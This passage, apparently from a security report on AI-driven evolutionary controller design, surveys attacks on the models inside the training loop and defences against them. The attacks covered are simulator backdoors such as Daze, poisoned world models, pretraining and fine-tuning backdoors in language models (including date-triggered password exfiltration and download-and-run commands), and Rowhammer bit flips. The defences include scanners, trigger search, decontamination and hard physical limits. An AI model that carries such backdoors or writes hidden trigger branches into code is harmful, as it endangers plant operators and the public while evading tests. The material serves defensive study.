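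The paper also compares how many of the grid's cells each product's learning features expose. It gives two for OpenClaw. For Hermes it gives four in one place and seven in another, so its claim that Hermes exposes 3.5 times as many holds only for the count of seven. The grid has no rows for sensors or the plant model, so it would need new ones to cover a physical plant.

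## Experiments: compromised models inside the training loop

In EvoMAL, an attacker put harmful code in the library, and language models with no hidden fault copied it. An attacker can also corrupt a model that the loop relies on. The proposer model writes the candidates and the plant model determines which ones score well, so a fault in either can affect every generation even if the archive and the objective are untouched. Researchers have attacked both kinds of model, but none of the experiments below used an evolutionary loop, so applying their results to evolved controllers is inference.

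### A plant model that overstates the outflow

In the first tank example, a plant model whose pump drew 3 litres a minute instead of 2 led the search to a rule that overfilled the real tank by 10 cm. More generally, if the model's pump draws 2 + e litres and the search can change only the first number in the rule, it returns

inflow = 2 + e + 0.1 × (50 − reading).

The real tank then settles 10e cm too high. With e = 5 it reaches the rim, and any larger error makes it overflow.

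The rule that works on the real tank also scores badly on the false model. With e = 1 and 1 cm of depth per litre, it lets the simulated level sink towards 40 cm, and a ten-minute trial that starts at 50 cm scores about −2,200. A longer search only fits the candidates more closely to the wrongly modelled pump.

An attacker can create this error by editing the simulator's code or by forging the record engineers use to estimate the outflow. Either way, the first run on the real tank would expose the error. A backdoored model is harder to catch because it predicts correctly nearly all the time and favours a harmful response only in one rare situation.

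### A simulator that trains in a backdoor

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor for reinforcement learners in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. Their attacker publishes a simulator but cannot see or change the rewards, which the victim's own code computes. The attack, Daze, works in three steps.

1. At rare random moments, the simulator adds a trigger to the readings it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator skips that action and continues normally.
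3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones.

Random actions do badly in almost any task, so the agent loses reward when it ignores the trigger but not when it obeys it. Rathbun and colleagues prove that if random behaviour is never optimal, every optimal policy in the tampered simulator takes the chosen action whenever the trigger appears. Such a policy is also optimal in the untampered simulator, so ordinary tests don't reveal the tampering.

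They trained agents on three standard control tasks, with the trigger in 1% of steps, and on two robot tasks of their own. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Chosen action taken after trigger | Normal reward, tampered simulator | Normal reward, clean simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
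| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

The differences in normal reward are similar to or smaller than the variation between training runs. Rathbun and colleagues then put the last two policies on real robots. When the trigger appeared, one robot accelerated into a collision and the other turned sharply and dropped its ball. The robot tests were demonstrations, and the percentages in the table come from simulation.

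On the tank, the trigger could be a maintenance flag that the simulator raises in 1% of readings, or about six times in a ten-minute trial. If the candidate doesn't respond by opening the inlet fully, the simulator sets random inflows between 0 and 10 litres a minute for the next eight seconds. The inflows average 5 litres a minute, so each episode adds about 0.4 cm of water. A candidate that ignores the flag loses roughly 500 points per trial, so selection would favour one that opens the inlet when the flag is raised. Anyone who could raise the flag on the real tank could then open the inlet.

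The proof covers only optimal policies, and an evolutionary search might never try the harmful response. However, Daze shortens the random episode as the agent's action gets closer to the chosen action, so even a partial match would improve a candidate's score.

Rathbun and colleagues know of no defence that applies directly. Many defences compare behaviour with clean training data, which a victim of this attack doesn't have. Simulators also often include random disturbances to make controllers robust, and these can mask the attack. As a precaution, they advise using simulators whose code people can inspect.

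### Learned world models

Code inspection helps little with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody can read like source code. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a poisoned world model can poison other systems when developers train them on its predictions. An evolutionary search that scores candidates on a world model would use those predictions in much the same way.

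Two attacks show how a compromised world model could corrupt an agent's behaviour. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), the attacker manipulates the model through images alone. When a trigger object is in the scene, the predicted future collapses unless the robot takes a predetermined action, so a policy trained on those predictions learns to take it. *TrojanWorld* (2026) freezes the decision-making part of an agent and retrains only its world model, on a mix of clean data and recordings that contain the trigger. The agent then chooses the attacker's action because the world model gives it a false forecast.

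### A backdoored proposer in the loop

A backdoored proposer model can write new harmful programs for as long as the search runs, whereas a planted program enters the archive only once. Each new program looks like ordinary variation. If the model adds a hidden date branch to 1% of the programs it writes, the chance of at least one such program in a 200-round search like *EvoSignal*'s is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Selection does not remove the branch because it doesn't affect fitness in short trials. If later edits leave it intact, a program with 70 edits in its ancestry has about an even chance of carrying such a branch.

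Deleting the affected programs does not stop the attack, because the proposer will write more of them. In this respect, the attack is closer to Thompson's compiler than the poisoned benchmark is. The trigger could also be something that appears in every prompt, such as the plant's name or the path to the project folder.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Language models learn from huge collections of public text, to which an attacker can contribute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data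 and repeated each set-up three times.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

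In fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor here made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success.

Souly and colleagues did not test harmful code, or whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The figure of 250 is not a general constant either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

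### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands.

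One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear in the company's normal work without any action by the attacker. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
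| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Scoring the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than scoring a single attempt, but this measure suits an evolutionary loop, which calls its proposer hundreds or thousands of times. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

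Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine repair, produced the 92.7%, while those that showed an agent following the rule in a conversation produced only 3.2%. The more effective kind is also harder to filter out, because it reads like ordinary technical writing.

These results do not show that 250 documents can install a harmful command. A poison rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents here. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger, in a single training run. The command was also a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining can teach a model to write harmful code adapted to each project, as a hidden branch in an evolving controller would require.

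An attacker who can fine-tune a model and republish it has more control. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to give an openly available agent a backdoor that sends out passwords only when the system date is in 2026, so tests run with the date set to any other year would miss it.

### Detecting a poisoned code model

The best results so far come from scanners that look for specific weaknesses. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which only needs to query a model. It gives the model 20 unfinished programs that should lead to secure code and tries many possible next words. If the model keeps producing the same code structure for different programs, a second language model checks whether that structure is insecure.

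Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of which they had poisoned to write one of three vulnerabilities. One of the three was the disabled certificate check that Roesner and Kohno used. CodeScan's F1 score averaged about 0.98, and it raised false alarms in 7.4% of tests on clean models, compared with about 70% for an earlier scanner, BAIT.

The defender must list the vulnerabilities in advance, which is feasible for web software because security researchers have catalogued its common mistakes. Control programs have no such catalogue, and a command that looks dangerous, such as opening an inlet fully, is sometimes correct. Insecure output also doesn't prove poisoning. Roesner and Kohno had to drop two combinations of model and vulnerability from their early tests because the models often wrote the insecure version even on clean tasks.

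Another approach, used in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), is to search for phrases similar to the trigger. For a model whose trigger was a deployment marker, the method listed phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a useful lead.

An operator who fine-tuned the proposer can also trace a bad program back to the training examples that caused it. The tracing tool in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) does this for backdoored completions, and wrongly flagged only 28 to 69 of 80,000 clean examples in each test.

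### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, clean training after the poisoning did not remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a different treatment on an 8-billion-parameter model. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the model, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

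Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the unknown backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new behaviour. The second step removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. With one form of this training, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

Backdoors were harder to remove when the attacker had installed several together, and the first step then erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a treated model that behaved normally. The backdoors in this study triggered fixed actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money, so it is unclear whether the treatment would remove a tendency to write subtly harmful code.

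If a loop also trains its proposer on its own results, harmful programs in the archive could put the habit back into the weights and undo the treatment. Lin and colleagues warn in their survey of self-evolving agents that developers cannot reverse a change to the weights precisely, as they can an edit to text. An operator should therefore save a copy of the model before each round of training.

### Flipped bits in memory

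An attacker can also change a sound model after the operator has loaded it. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and some bits affect its value far more than others. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 655, while flipping the last bit changes it by less than 0.1%. Errors in a plant model can be harder to notice. In standard binary formats, flipping one bit can make the tank model's pump draw 3 litres a minute instead of 2.

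Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory without permission to write to them. The attacker's program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first did this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, in *GPUHammer*. The attacker was an ordinary user sharing an Nvidia A6000 with the victim. A single well-placed flip cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

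Two of the four flips the researchers tried on the models hit less important bits and had almost no effect. They found no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, stops the attack on the A6000, but it slows AI programs by 3–10%, and many systems leave it off.

Later attacks can do less obvious damage. *SBFA* (2025) reduces large language models to near-random answers with one flip, but keeps the changed weight within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values would miss it. *TFL* (2026) cites earlier attacks that bypassed a model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips, or made it give fluent but wrong answers. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) concludes that a drop in accuracy alone does not fully describe a flip's effects.

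In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used flipped bits to gain control of all the memory on an A6000, again with error correction off. They changed one instruction in the loaded code of a mathematical library, which reduced model accuracy to as low as 0% without altering any weights. They could also take over the whole computer.

A proposer that gave random answers would write programs that don't run, and the operators would soon notice. A slightly altered plant model is more dangerous because the search would continue normally. Reloading the model repairs its weights, but scores from the altered model stay in the archive until someone recomputes them.

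### What a signature on a model proves

A valid signature shows that the developer released exactly these weights. A developer who did not notice poison in the training text would still sign the poisoned model. The signature covers only the file on disk, so it stays valid when bits change in memory.

Operators can rehash the loaded weights during the run, which would catch altered weights but not the altered library in *GPUBreach*. They can also run the model regularly on fixed inputs and compare the outputs with results recorded on another machine. This could expose both kinds of change if they affect those outputs, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in the published model.

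Signed records still help with tracing if each one also names the candidate's proposer and plant model.

### Checking a plant model against the plant and other models

A few fresh readings from a trusted sensor can expose a wrong outflow, just as they can expose a model fitted to a forged record. If operators shut the tank's inlet for a minute, the false model predicts that the level will fall by 3 cm, but it falls by only 2 cm.

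Measurements under ordinary conditions are much less likely to reveal a backdoor. For an attack like Daze, operators could feed recorded commands from the real tank into the simulator and compare the levels step by step. If tampering starts at random in 1% of steps, a 300-step test has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. Turning off deliberate random disturbances during this test, where possible, would make the mismatch easier to recognise.

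Another check uses plant models from separate suppliers. Suppose one model has the pump drawing 3 litres and another correctly has 2. A cautious designer might score each candidate on both and keep the worse score. The rules that start with 2 and 3 then both score about −2,200, because each fails on one model. The rule

inflow = 2.5 + 0.1 × (50 − reading)

scores about −1,100 on both, so the search prefers it, and the real tank settles at 55 cm. Taking the worse score has halved the error without removing it. With a third model that is also correct, the median score favours the right rule. With only two, a large disagreement should stop the search until someone measures the real outflow.

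As with evaluators, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right if they share an error, for example because two teams fitted them to the same forged record. Scoring a candidate on a clean second model would not by itself reveal a Daze-style backdoor, because the candidate performs normally when the trigger is absent.

Comparing proposers is less informative because two unpoisoned language models usually write different programs for the same prompt. Alternating between models reduces the share of programs that a poisoned model writes, but programs from the other models can still inherit its code. None of the attack studies described here tested these cross-checks on an evolving controller, so the arithmetic is the only support for them.

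### Trials on the plant within fixed limits

A trial on the real tank tests the candidate without relying on any plant model. To make the trial safe, engineers can add a guard outside the evolving program that shuts the inlet whenever a protected sensor reads 70 cm or more. The candidate must have no way to change this limit or switch the guard off.

With the rule from the 3-litre model, the level rises from 50 to about 56 cm in ten minutes. The trial scores about −2,200 instead of the 0 the model predicted, so the operators can reject both the rule and the model without the level reaching the limit. With the worst rule above, from a model that overstates the outflow by 5 litres, the level reaches 70 cm after about five minutes and the guard stops the trial. Even with the inlet fully open, the level rises by only 8 cm a minute, so a guard that checks every second has plenty of time to stop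 the trial.

A trial of normal operation would not reveal the date branch or the response to the maintenance flag. But if the guard stays in place after deployment, it shuts the inlet when either one opens it, even if nobody has found the backdoor. For command-line agents, Hu and colleagues similarly recommend checking each action before it runs, which they consider more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data.

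The guard prevents only the harm that its limit describes. A backdoored program could still hold the tank at 69 cm, let it run dry or wear out the valve with constant small movements. Engineers have to anticipate each of these and set a separate limit for it. The guard also needs protection at least as strong as the controller's, since the Triton attackers targeted the safety system itself.
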